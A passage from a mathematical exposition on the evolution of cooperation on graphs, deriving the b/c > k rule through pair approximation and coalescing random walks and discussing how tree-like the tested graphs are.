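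(k − i) g_B / [i g_A + (k − i) g_B],

where g_A and g_B are the fitness values of players next to the dead A-player. In the donation game both kinds of competitor earn b more than they would next to a dead B-player, because the dead player was a cooperator. If the B-player's offspring wins, p falls by 1/N and p(AA) falls by 2i/(kN).

Without selection (w = 0), every neighbour is equally likely to fill the empty site. Averaged over all neighbourhoods, the probability that a B-player dies and is replaced by an A-player is (1 − p)q(A|B), and the probability of the reverse is p q(B|A). Both equal p(AB), so the expected change in p is zero.

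The frequency of AA pairs does change, even without selection. Its expected change in one time step is

[2/(kN)] p(AB) [1 + (k − 1)q(A|B) − (k − 1)q(A|A)].

When an A-player's offspring replaces a B-player, one of the offspring's k neighbours is its parent, an A-player. The other k − 1 were neighbours of the B-player, so each is an A-player with probability q(A|B). The population therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q(A|B) links between A-players on average. When a B-player's offspring replaces an A-player, one of the offspring's neighbours is its parent, a B-player. Each of the other k − 1 is an A-player with probability q(A|A), so the population loses (k − 1)q(A|A) links between A-players on average.

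### Why pairs settle before the overall share moves

Every replacement of one strategy by the other rearranges pairs, whether or not payoffs matter. But the share p has a trend only because fitter players win more often, and under weak selection this advantage is tiny. Suppose k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, and a defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours dies. If q(A|A) = 2/3 and q(A|B) = 1/3, the cooperators earn 6 on average and the defectors 5. Their fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.04, so a cooperator fills the site with a probability of 50.2% instead of 50%.

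Without selection, the equation for pairs becomes an equation for the correlation r alone. If each individual updates once per unit of time on average,

dr/dt = (2/k)(1 − r)[1 − (k − 1)r].

The share p does not appear, so clustering develops at the same speed whether cooperators are rare or common. For k = 4 and players placed at random, r rises from 0 to 0.24 after one time unit, 0.30 after two and 0.33 after four, where it levels off. With the payoffs above, selection takes about 60 time units to raise the share of cooperators from 50% to 60%.

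Chance also moves p, and does so faster in small populations. By Ohtsuki and colleagues' variance formula, chance typically shifts a share of 50% by about 0.8 percentage points in the first two time units after the pairs have settled if N = 10,000, and by about 8 points if N = 100. The pairs therefore settle much faster than p changes only if the population is large and selection is weak. Ohtsuki and colleagues state their results for N much larger than k.

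This separation lets Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that r always has its settled value, which leaves only p to follow. The method requires k > 2 because on a ring, where k = 2, r never settles while both strategies remain. It keeps rising towards 1 as like players gather in ever longer blocks.

### How strongly like players cluster

The pairs settle when gains and losses of AA links balance, which happens when 1 + (k − 1)q(A|B) = (k − 1)q(A|A). Hence

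q(A|A) − q(A|B) = 1/(k − 1).

The share of A-players among all neighbours must be p, so p = p q(A|A) + (1 − p)q(A|B). Combining the two equations gives

q(A|A) = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1),

q(A|B) = p − p/(k − 1).

With k = 4 and p = 0.5, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 2/3, and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 1/3. The next table gives these probabilities for other shares of cooperators at the same k.

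| Share of cooperators | Chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates | Chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 93% | 60% |

The difference is always one third, so once the pairs have settled, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators, even when cooperators are very rare. A single cooperator that has just appeared has no cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues express the result as a number of neighbours. Among any k − 1 of its neighbours, an A-player has on average one more A-player than a B-player has.

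This assortment comes from local reproduction. Offspring settle next to their parents, and imitators live next to the player they copied, so matching pairs form without players seeking out their own kind or cooperators having any advantage. Later replacements break up some of these pairs while new births create others, and the two processes balance at a correlation of 1/(k − 1). The correlation is weaker when players have more neighbours, because the parent is then a smaller part of a player's surroundings.

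Ohtsuki and colleagues describe the results of the pair approximation as exact on Bethe lattices. For the assortment without selection, we can check this by tracing the ancestry of two neighbours backwards in time, which does not require the closure. Each step back leads from an offspring to its parent, which was a random neighbour. On a Bethe lattice, one of the k possible steps brings the two lines of ancestry closer together and the other k − 1 take them further apart. Let h be the probability that two lines one link apart ever meet. They meet at once with probability 1/k. Otherwise they are two links apart, and must first get back to one link apart and then meet, which has probability h². So

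h = 1/k + [(k − 1)/k] h².

The solution below 1 is h = 1/(k − 1). If the lines meet, the two neighbours inherited the same strategy. If they never meet, the neighbours' strategies are independent, provided that players were placed at random at the start. An A-player's neighbour is therefore an A-player with probability

1/(k − 1) + [1 − 1/(k − 1)] p,

which is the same as p + (1 − p)/(k − 1). For k = 4, a neighbour shares a common ancestor with probability 1/3 and is otherwise a random draw. The pair approximation thus gets this result exactly right on a Bethe lattice, even though its closure is not exact for every triple.

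Ohtsuki and Nowak find that pairs settle at these same frequencies under birth-death, death-birth and imitation updating, and that pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating in their analysis. When selection is weak, cooperators therefore have as many cooperating neighbours on average under birth-death updating, where selection never favours them, as under death-birth updating, where it can.

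## The rule b/c > k and how it was tested

This assortment leads directly to a condition for cooperation. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant site under death-birth updating. Both received the same payoff from the individual that died, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can make a difference. Because q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1), the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. This brings it an extra b, but it also pays c to each of its k neighbours. Its advantage over the defector is

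b(k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)] − ck = b − ck.

Cooperators therefore tend to win vacant sites if b/c > k, the rule Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006. One extra benefit must exceed the cost of helping all k neighbours, so cooperation is easier to sustain when individuals have few neighbours. In the earlier example, with k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is 1.

### From one contest to the fixation probability

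A payoff advantage in a single contest does not yet give the chance that one cooperator's strategy takes over. To calculate this chance, Ohtsuki and colleagues use a diffusion approximation, a standard method in population genetics. It treats the share p of cooperators as a continuous quantity that selection pushes in one direction while chance moves it up and down. Once the pairs have settled, the average change in p per death is

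M = w (k − 2)/[(k − 1)N] × (b − ck) p(1 − p),

and the variance of the change is

V = 2(k − 2)/[(k − 1)N²] × p(1 − p).

Both formulas contain the frequency of cooperator-defector pairs, p(CD) = p(1 − p)(k − 2)/(k − 1), because the share of cooperators can change only through links between unlike players. This frequency cancels in the ratio M/V = wN(b − ck)/2, so the strength of selection relative to chance does not depend on the share of cooperators.

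Let φ(y) be the probability that cooperators take over from a starting share y. Averaged over everything that can happen in the next step, this probability must equal its present value, which gives the equation Mφ′ + (V/2)φ″ = 0. Under weak selection its solution is approximately

φ(y) = y + (wN/2)(b − ck) y(1 − y).

Without selection, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its starting share. A single cooperator has y = 1/N, so its fixation probability is above 1/N exactly when b/c > k. The same formula shows that a single defector's fixation probability is then below 1/N. With N = 1,000, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.0001, selection raises the cooperator's chance from 0.1% to 0.105%. The approximate solution requires wN(b − ck) to be small, but solving the equation without this simplification gives the same threshold.

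The pair approximation does not apply to rings, but the exact threshold for long rings, b/c > 2, fits the rule. *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter, 2007) later obtained the general threshold b/c > k without the approximation, by calculating how likely individuals at different distances are to share a recent ancestor. The result applies to regular graphs that look the same from every node and includes a correction for finite populations.

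### Why other update rules have other thresholds

Under birth-death updating, as on the ring of six, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator again has one more cooperator than the defector among its other k − 1 neighbours. But the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by ck. Selection therefore never favours cooperation, however large b is. The same holds for pairwise comparison.

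Under imitation, where the occupant of the site also competes, a cooperator trying to convert a defector has an advantage of b − ck over a defecting neighbour of the site and −ck over the occupant. When we average over all neighbourhoods at the settled pair frequencies, including those where a cooperator may switch to defection, these two advantages receive weights in the ratio k to 2:

k(b − ck) + 2(−ck) = k[b − (k + 2)c].

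Under imitation updating, cooperation is favoured if b/c > k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe imitation as death-birth updating on a graph where each individual is its own neighbour. If we count the link from an individual to itself twice, because both ends are at the same node, every node has degree k + 2 and the original rule applies.

| Update rule | Who competes | Condition for cooperation | With k = 4 |
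|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Neighbours of the vacant site | b/c > k | b/c > 4 |
| Imitation | Neighbours of the site and its occupant | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | Two players who are neighbours | None | Never |

Biologists explain the difference through competition between relatives. Helping a neighbour gives it more offspring, which may then take sites from the helper's own offspring. Grafen and Archetti study how far from an individual this competition reaches. They find that at a certain distance, limited dispersal slows selection on altruism but does not change its direction. This happens in the donation game under birth-death updating, where clustering slows the cooperators' decline but cannot stop it.

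### An earlier condition with a higher threshold

The pair approximation had already produced a different condition. Van Baalen and Rand (1998), in *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism*, used it to work out when a few altruists can invade a population of selfish individuals. Sites in their model can be empty, and an individual can reproduce only if there is an empty site next to it. Altruists raise their neighbours' birth rate at a cost to their own. If individuals stay where they were born, rare altruists increase when

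b/c > k²/(k − 1).

For k = 4, Van Baalen and Rand's threshold for b/c is about 5.3, while the rule b/c > k gives 4. Ohtsuki and colleagues attributed the gap to the fact that Van Baalen and Rand asked whether rare altruists increase, while a fixation probability also depends on the later stages, until the last defector disappears.

This explanation is unconvincing for the donation game. Under death-birth updating the advantage b − ck does not depend on how common cooperators are, so once the pairs have settled, rare cooperators increase under the same condition that gives them a fixation probability above 1/N. Lion and Gandon (2009), in *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, reject it too, and trace the gap to the empty sites. They write both conditions in the same form,

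[(k − 1)/k] b r > c,

where r = q(C|C) − q(C|D) is the measure of clustering from the previous section. The factor (k − 1)/k appears because a competing individual gets no help from the site it is trying to fill. If offspring replace individuals who have just died, r = 1/(k − 1), and the condition becomes b/c > k. If offspring need an empty site, the pair approximation gives r = 1/k, and the condition becomes van Baalen and Rand's.

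The pair approximation's value r = 1/k is inaccurate. Lion and Gandon simulated the model without selection on a random regular graph of 10,000 sites with k = 4. The pair approximation predicts r = 1/4 however crowded the habitat is, but in the simulations r was higher and approached 1/3 as the empty sites filled up. An approximation that also follows groups of three sites matched the simulations closely. The true threshold therefore lies between 4 and 5.3, and is close to 4 in a crowded habitat. In simulations on 900 sites, with a million runs per estimate, a single altruist had a higher fixation probability than a neutral mutant where the condition with the corrected r predicted it.

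Short cycles cannot be the main cause of this error, because a large random regular graph has few of them. The closure loses information that matters when sites can be empty. Lion and Gandon point out that the chance of two individuals sharing an ancestor then depends both on their distance and on whether the sites between them are empty or occupied. Without empty sites, the pair approximation gives the correct r on a graph without cycles, as the calculation with two lines of ancestry showed.

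Writing the rule in terms of r also clarifies its relation to Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, which states that altruism spreads if the benefit to the recipient times the relatedness between the two individuals exceeds the cost to the altruist. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted the similarity to b/c > k and suggested that 1/k corresponds to relatedness. Grafen (2007), in *Cyclical Altruism*, questions this analogy because the benefits and costs in Hamilton's rule must include the effects of competition and so are not the b and c of the game. In Lion and Gandon's version, the relatedness between neighbours is 1/(k − 1), and the remaining factor comes from the contested site.

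### The simulations of 2006

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on five kinds of graph with 100 and 500 nodes and average degrees from 2 to 10. Each run began with one cooperator at a random node and defectors at all the others, and ended when the cooperators had died out or taken over. Selection was weak (w = 0.01), so its effects were small, and they used a million runs to estimate each fixation probability. In a population of 100 without selection, about 10,000 of those runs would end in a takeover, and this number would typically vary by about 100, or 1%, by chance. They generated a new graph every thousand runs so that one unusual graph could not distort the result.

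One of the five kinds was the random regular graph. Their supplement describes the other four:

- On the cycles, each individual had k/2 neighbours on either side, so k had to be even.
- The lattices were hexagonal (k = 3), square (k = 4, or k = 8 with diagonal neighbours) and triangular (k = 6).
- The random graphs fixed only the average degree.
- The scale-free graphs had a few nodes with very many links.

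On all the graphs tested, the fixation probability of cooperators rose above 1/N close to b/c = k. Selection never favoured cooperators below this ratio, but b/c had to be somewhat higher than k before it did. Ohtsuki and colleagues concluded that, for a given population size, the rule is necessary but not sufficient. The gap was smaller for 500 nodes than for 100, as expected from a derivation that assumes N is much larger than k. It was larger on the random and scale-free graphs with an average degree of 10, where individuals differ in their number of neighbours. In separate simulations with 100 nodes, the results also agreed well with the threshold of k + 2 for imitation.

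Ohtsuki and colleagues had expected some discrepancy on graphs with cycles, because the pair approximation is formulated for Bethe lattices. They simulated random regular graphs instead of a Bethe lattice, since cutting an infinite tree down to a finite size creates problems at its boundary. But many of their other graphs had many short cycles. The clustering coefficient, which is the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked, is 1/2 on a long cycle with k = 4, 2/3 on one with k = 10, and 2/5 on the triangular lattice. The rule b/c > k was a good approximation on these graphs too, although Wang and colleagues list the absence of triangles among the assumptions that the pair approximation requires.

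Ohtsuki and colleagues report departures from the rule in small populations and on graphs with unequal degrees, but mention none associated with triangles. This is good evidence that short cycles do little harm to the rule, though it does not explain why. The evidence covers only the fixation criterion in the donation game under weak selection. It does not show that the pair approximation describes players' neighbourhoods correctly, or that it would predict the long-run share of cooperators under strong selection.

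### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the method to games with any payoffs and any number of strategies. For two strategies, let A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B, as in the coexistence game from the mean-field section. Let U_A and U_B be the average payoffs per game against random partners, so U_A = pa + (1 − p)b and U_B = pc + (1 − p)d.

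The settled pair frequencies have a simple interpretation. If we know the strategy of one of a player's neighbours, the other k − 1 are on average equivalent to k − 2 random draws plus one player of the same type. Under birth-death updating, an A-player and a B-player who are neighbours compete. Their payoffs are

(k − 2)U_A + a + b for the A-player, and

(k − 2)U_B + d + c for the B-player.

In each line, the first of the two extra terms comes from the additional player of the same type, and the second comes from the competitor. Dividing the difference by k − 2 gives U_A − U_B + H, with H = (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2). Hence, apart from a constant factor that sets the speed,

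dp/dt = p(1 − p)(U_A − U_B + H).

This is the ordinary replicator equation for a game with modified payoffs:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b + H |
| B | c − H | d |

The graph adds H to A's payoff against B and subtracts H from B's payoff against A. Payoffs between players of the same type stay the same. With more than two strategies, each pair has its own H. As k grows, H approaches zero and the equation becomes that of an unstructured population.

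The other update rules change only the formula for H. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) lists the terms for three rules. Pairwise comparison again behaves like birth-death updating. The last column applies these terms to the coexistence game with a = 0.7, b = 0.4, c = 1, d = 0 and k = 4.

| Update rule | Added term H | Equilibrium share of A |
|---|---|---|
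| No graph | 0 | 0.57 |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2) | 0.64 |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(a − d) + 3(b − c)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | 0.89 |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(a − d) + b − c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | 0.99 |

For birth-death updating, H = (0.7 + 0.4 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.05. This raises an A-player's payoff against B from 0.4 to 0.45 and lowers a B-player's payoff against A from 1 to 0.95. The two strategies do equally well when 0.7p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.95p, which gives A a share of p = 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. Morita's two equations give the same share when players do not move. With very fast movement they give 0.29, so clustering more than doubles the share of A under the same update rule.

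Ohtsuki and Nowak divide H into two effects. The difference a − d measures assortment, since clustered players mostly meet their own type and the strategy that does better against itself gains. The difference b − c measures what they call spite, the advantage of giving a competitor less than one receives from it. The two effects have equal weight under birth-death updating, where competitors are neighbours and play against each other. Under death-birth updating, competitors are neighbours of the same vacant site and usually do not play against each other, so assortment has k + 1 times the weight of spite. Under imitation updating, the relative weight of assortment is between these two values.

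These weights can decide whether a graph helps or harms cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each gets a benefit b if at least one of them shovels. Shoveling has a cost c for a driver who does it alone, or c/2 each if both shovel. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, an unstructured population settles at 29% cooperators. On a regular graph with k = 4, the equation gives 64% under death-birth updating but only 7% under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison. Under the last two rules, the graph reduces cooperation whenever b/c is below 3/2. Ohtsuki and Nowak compare this with earlier simulations by Hauert and Doebeli, who found that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation in this game. The agreement is only qualitative, because those simulations did not use weak selection.

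A coordination game, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, shows how the equation relates to fixation probabilities. With a = 2.8, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, everyone is better off if all play A, but A is risky because it earns nothing against B. In an unstructured population, A spreads only if its share is above 53%. With k = 4, this threshold falls to 45% under death-birth updating and rises to 55% under birth-death updating. Both thresholds are too high for selection to favour a single A-player. By Ohtsuki and colleagues' diffusion calculation, its fixation probability is above 1/N only if A has the advantage when it makes up a third of the population. This condition makes no difference in the donation game, where the advantage is the same at every share.

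For the noisy prisoner's dilemma, where a = 1, b = 0, c = T and d = 0, the equation with pairwise comparison gives

U_C − U_D + H = −(T − 1)[p + 1/(k − 2)].

This is negative for every T above 1. Under weak selection, cooperators therefore die out in the pair approximation as they do in the mean-field approximation, even though the pair approximation accounts for clustering. Something that weak selection leaves out must therefore explain why cooperators survived above T = 1 in the simulations of Vukov and colleagues.

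## What it means for a graph to be locally like a tree

The pair approximation assumes a Bethe lattice, but simulations run on finite graphs, and a finite regular graph of degree k ≥ 2 always contains cycles. A walk from any node that never turns back can always continue, because every node has a second link to leave by. Since the graph is finite, the walk must eventually return to a node it has already visited. In practice, the important property is the number of short cycles.

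### Bethe lattices and Cayley trees

A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A Bethe lattice is an infinite tree in which every node has k neighbours, so it has neither a centre nor a boundary. A Cayley tree is finite and starts from a central node with k neighbours. Each of these gets k − 1 new neighbours, and so on for a chosen number of shells. The nodes in the last shell have only one neighbour each.

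Even a very large Cayley tree cannot stand in for a Bethe lattice, because its last shell always contains too large a share of the nodes to ignore. With k = 4 and three shells, 36 of the 53 nodes are end nodes. As the tree grows, their share approaches (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 2/3 for k = 4 and 8/9 for k = 10. On a 100 by 100 square lattice, fewer than 4% of the nodes lie on the edge, and this share shrinks as the lattice grows. In simulations, joining opposite sides of the lattice removes the edge and gives every node the same surroundings, as in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023). A tree's boundary cannot be removed this way, because joining its end nodes would create cycles.

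Under death-birth updating, when an end node dies, its only neighbour fills the site, whatever that neighbour's payoff. With k = 4, payoffs therefore have no effect on about two thirds of updates.

Ostilli (2011), in *Cayley Trees and Bethe Lattices, a concise analysis for mathematicians and physicists*, gives the example of the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. The atoms align spontaneously below a critical temperature on a Bethe lattice with k > 2, but never on a Cayley tree, however large it is. A tree with N nodes has N − 1 links, so its average degree is 2 − 2/N, which is too low for alignment. *Linked cluster expansion on trees* likewise warns that extrapolating from finite trees to a Bethe lattice generally fails.

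The terminology is inconsistent. The supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues uses "Bethe lattices" and "Cayley trees" as synonyms, and Ostilli notes that many physicists now call a random regular graph a "Bethe lattice".

### Random regular graphs as a substitute

A random regular graph has no boundary, and almost all of its cycles are long. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes how to build one by giving every node k link ends and joining these ends in random pairs.

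The expected number of cycles of length L follows from a short calculation. There are about N^L ways to choose L nodes in order, and each possible cycle appears 2L times among them, because it can start at any of its nodes and run in either direction. Each node on the cycle uses two of its link ends, which gives k(k − 1) choices per node. Two given ends form a pair with probability of about 1/(kN). The expected number of cycles is therefore

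[N^L/(2L)] × [k(k − 1)/(kN)]^L = (k − 1)^L/(2L).

The population size N cancels. In *Short cycles in random regular graphs*, McKay, Wormald and Wysocka (2004) prove this formula for large graphs and show that the numbers of cycles of different short lengths behave like independent Poisson variables.

For a random regular graph with k = 4, the formula gives an average of about 4.5 triangles, 10 cycles of length four and 24 of length five, whether the graph has 10,000 nodes or a million. With 10,000 nodes, these cycles pass through fewer than 2% of the nodes on average. A square lattice of the same size and degree has 10,000 cycles of length four.

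A graph is locally tree-like if the chance of finding a cycle within a fixed distance of a randomly chosen node approaches zero as the graph grows. A few short cycles nearly always remain. The probability that a large random regular graph with k = 4 has no triangles is e^(−4.5), or about 1%. The graph also resembles a tree only over short distances. A Cayley tree with k = 4 and eight shells has 13,121 nodes, so a regular graph with k = 4 and 10,000 nodes must have a cycle of at most 16 links within eight steps of every node.

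### Small, dense random graphs

Because the number of triangles does not grow with N, the clustering coefficient of a random regular graph falls as the graph gets larger. Each triangle links three pairs of neighbours, and the graph has Nk(k − 1)/2 such pairs in total. Hence

C ≈ (k − 1)²/(kN).

With k = 10 there are about 120 triangles, so C is about 0.0008 in a graph of 10,000 nodes and about 0.08 in a graph of 100. The proof by McKay and colleagues does not cover a graph this small, because for triangles it requires (k − 1)⁵, here 59,049, to be much smaller than N. But a direct estimate for 100 nodes gives nearly the same value. Two neighbours of a player have nine other links each. Each of the first neighbour's nine could join any of 979 free link ends, nine of which belong to the second neighbour. The chance that the two neighbours are linked is therefore about 81/979, or 8%.

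Cycles of length four are even more common. A tree with k = 10 has 101 nodes within two steps of its centre, more than the whole graph contains, so every node must lie on a cycle of length three or four. Two neighbours of the same player have on average about 0.7 other neighbours in common, compared with 2/3 on the square lattice with four neighbours. By this measure, the small random graph is no closer to a tree than the lattice.

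Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated some random regular graphs of this size and degree, so the agreement with b/c > k there is little evidence about trees. Their graphs with k = 4, or with 500 nodes, were closer to trees. Vukov and colleagues used far larger graphs, with k = 4 and 40,000 to 4 million nodes, but their results at low noise still depended on the size of the graph. They attributed this dependence to small loops.

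### Why a clustering coefficient of zero is not enough

*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) counts the neighbours that two linked players share on several lattices. Dividing the average by k − 1 gives the clustering coefficient, C. On the square lattice with eight neighbours, for example, players side by side share four neighbours and diagonal neighbours share two. The average is three, so C = 3/7.

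| Graph | Degree k | Neighbours shared by two linked players | C | Shortest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe lattice | any | 0 | 0 | none |
| Large random regular graph | 4 | almost always 0 | close to 0 | usually 3 |
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Ring | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2 | 2/5 | 3 |
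| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 2 or 4 | 3/7 | 3 |

The kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners and enclose hexagons. Small-world networks lie between a ring and a random graph because they are made by redirecting some of a ring's links at random. If each node in the ring has k = 4 neighbors, redirecting each link with probability 10% lowers the clustering coefficient C from 0.5 to about 0.36, according to a formula in Wang and Su (2026), *Public goods games on any population structure*.

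The condition C = 0, which Wang and colleagues set for the pair approximation, is therefore weaker than being locally tree-like. The honeycomb, square and cubic lattices all satisfy it, yet every node lies on several short cycles. The relevant quantity is the number of short cycles per node, not the length of the shortest cycle. The shortest cycle has six edges on the honeycomb lattice and usually three on a large random regular graph, but the random graph is much more like a tree because hardly any of its nodes are near a short cycle.

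Graphs with many triangles can also resemble trees on a larger scale. Vukov and colleagues built a random graph in which every player belongs to two triangles, as on the kagome lattice, but the triangles are connected at random. Both graphs have k = 4 and C = 1/3, but only the kagome lattice has a hexagon next to every node. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived at higher temptations on the random graph of triangles than on the kagome lattice. They also survived at higher temptations on the ordinary random regular graph than on the square lattice, both with k = 4 and C = 0. Degree and clustering are equal within each comparison, so they cannot explain the difference, which Vukov and colleagues attribute to the longer loops.

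### Independence depends on the process

The pair closure requires that a player's neighbours be independent of each other once we know that player's strategy. This condition depends on the process that runs on the graph, so it is different from the absence of short cycles, which is a property of the graph.

For the Ising model in equilibrium, the first property implies the second. The probability of an arrangement of atoms is a product of factors, one for each link (and one for each atom if there is an external field). If we fix the state of one atom on a tree and remove it, the tree splits into separate branches. No factor connects two branches, so they are independent, which is why Bethe's approximation is exact on a Bethe lattice.

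No such product formula holds for a population whose members keep copying each other. Two neighbours may have inherited their strategy from a player who has since been replaced, as in the earlier example of an A-player replaced by a B-player. We can calculate the size of this effect for three players in a row on a Bethe lattice with k = 4 and no selection by tracing their ancestry backwards.

Two players who are two steps apart share an ancestor with probability 1/9. Under the closure, the player between them would then always share it too. Solving the equations for three lines of ancestry numerically gives a probability of about 0.018 that the outer two share an ancestor and the middle player does not. If p is the share of A-players, the true frequency of the pattern ABA is therefore

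p(ABA) ≈ 0.018 p(1 − p) + 0.41 p²(1 − p),

while the closure gives 0.44 p²(1 − p). The first term comes from outer players with a common ancestor, and the second from three unrelated players. The two results agree when half the population plays A. When only 1% does, the pattern is about five times as common as the closure predicts, although the graph has no cycles at all.

### What is exact on a Bethe lattice

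Ohtsuki and colleagues state without proof in their supplement that pair-approximation results are exact for Bethe lattices. For fixation probabilities, this can only refer to a limit of ever larger graphs that are locally tree-like, because a Bethe lattice is infinite and so has no finite population size N and no benchmark 1/N.

In that limit, the statement is correct for the donation game under weak selection. A player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from its neighbours minus its own costs, so the effect of selection depends only on how often two players at a given distance have the same strategy. On a Bethe lattice, two players d steps apart share an ancestor with probability 1/(k − 1)^d. The closure implies exactly this correlation, so its errors in the triple frequencies do not affect the threshold b/c > k.

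Other two-strategy games, with payoffs a, b, c and d, depend on the triples whenever a + d differs from b + c. In the coexistence game with k = 4 and birth-death updating, the pair approximation puts the equilibrium share of A at 64.3%. Replacing the closure with the true triple frequencies gives about 65.5%, so the approximation's error is small. Both calculations assume weak selection, where ancestry hardly depends on payoffs. This assumption fails under strong selection, and Vukov and colleagues found that the pair approximation then gave only rough estimates of the critical temptation, even on random regular graphs.

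## Why triangles do not change the two-player rule on regular graphs

The rule b/c > k also held in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations on graphs with many triangles, where the pair approximation has no justification. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives the exact condition for cooperation under death-birth updating on any graph, in the limit of weak selection and without a closure. On regular graphs, this condition depends on the degree and the population size but not on triangles, so the rule can hold even where the pair approximation is not justified.

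### Tracing ancestries backwards

Without selection, an individual's line of ancestry is a random walk back in time, as in the earlier calculation for the Bethe lattice. The lines of two individuals are coalescing random walks, which move independently until they meet at the site of their most recent common ancestor and then move together.

The coalescence time τ(i, j) is the expected number of steps, counted over both walks, until the walks from i and j meet. It is 0 if i and j are the same node. Otherwise one of the two walks, chosen at random, takes a step, and the remaining time is the coalescence time from the new positions. Hence

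τ(i, j) = 1 + ½[average of τ(i′, j) over the neighbours i′ of i + average of τ(i, j′) over the neighbours j′ of j].

This gives one linear equation for each pair of nodes, or N(N − 1)/2 in total, instead of one for each of the 2^N states. Allen and colleagues solved the equations for a graph of 2,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, which took two minutes on a laptop from 2011.

On the ring of six, the coalescence time is 5 for neighbours, 8 for individuals two places apart and 9 for individuals on opposite sides. We can check the first value with the equation. When one neighbour's line takes a step, it either meets the other neighbour's line or ends up two places from it, so the time is 1 + ½(0 + 8) = 5.

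The condition for cooperation uses t_n, the average coalescence time between the start and end of an n-step random walk. The walk starts at a random node of a regular graph and may double back. On the ring of six, t₁ = 5. A two-step walk returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. A three-step walk ends at a neighbour with probability ¾ and on the opposite side with probability ¼, so t₃ = ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6.

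Suppose that one randomly chosen individual starts as a cooperator and all the others start as defectors. Allen and colleagues show that, without selection, the coalescence time τ(i, j) is also the expected number of time steps in which the occupants of i and j have different strategies before one strategy takes over. The two occupants can differ at a given moment only if their lines of ancestry, traced back to the start, have not met.

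### A comparison with individuals two steps away

Under death-birth updating, an individual's competitors for a vacant site are two steps away. Under weak selection, a cooperator has a better than average chance of winning the site if its payoff exceeds the average payoff of all the site's neighbours, itself included. The mean of this neighbour average over all the sites the cooperator might compete for is the expected payoff at the end of a two-step random walk from the cooperator.

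Let t_end be the expected time until one strategy has taken over. In the donation game, a single cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N if

−c(t_end − t₀) + b(t_end − t₁) > −c(t_end − t₂) + b(t_end − t₃).

The left side is the cooperator's own payoff. The cooperator loses c the whole time, since t₀ = 0, and receives b from a neighbour while the neighbour has the same strategy, for a time t_end − t₁. The right side is the payoff of an individual two steps away. This individual loses c while it also cooperates, for a time t_end − t₂, and receives b from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator, for a time t_end − t₃.

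These times also include periods when both individuals defect. This does not affect the result, because for every pair, each extra unit of time in which the two individuals differ removes half a unit in which both cooperate. Allen and colleagues average payoffs over neighbours instead of summing them, which on a regular graph only rescales the strength of selection.

The time t_end cancels, leaving b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

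(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The numerator measures how much more often a cooperator pays the cost than its competitors do, and the denominator measures how much more often it receives the benefit. On the ring of six, the threshold is 4/(6 − 5) = 4, which is why selection opposed cooperation in the earlier example with b/c = 3.

### Only two-step returns matter

For a regular graph we can find t₁, t₂ and t₃ without solving any equations. Let p(n) be the probability that a random walk is back at its start after n steps, and consider the two ends of an n-step walk. If they are different nodes, one step back in time turns them into the ends of a walk with n + 1 steps and brings the meeting one step closer. This alone would give t_(n+1) = t_n − 1. But with probability p(n) the two ends are the same node. Such cases add nothing to t_n, while one more step separates the ends again. Two independent walks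 are at the same node 1/N of the time, so after leaving the same node they need N steps on average to meet again. Including these cases gives

t_(n+1) = t_n + N p(n) − 1.

A walk with no steps is always at its start, so p(0) = 1 and t₁ = N − 1. Nobody is their own neighbour, so p(1) = 0 and t₂ = N − 2. To return in two steps, a walk must go back along the link it has just used, which is one of the k links at the neighbour. Therefore p(2) = 1/k and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. The threshold is

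(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

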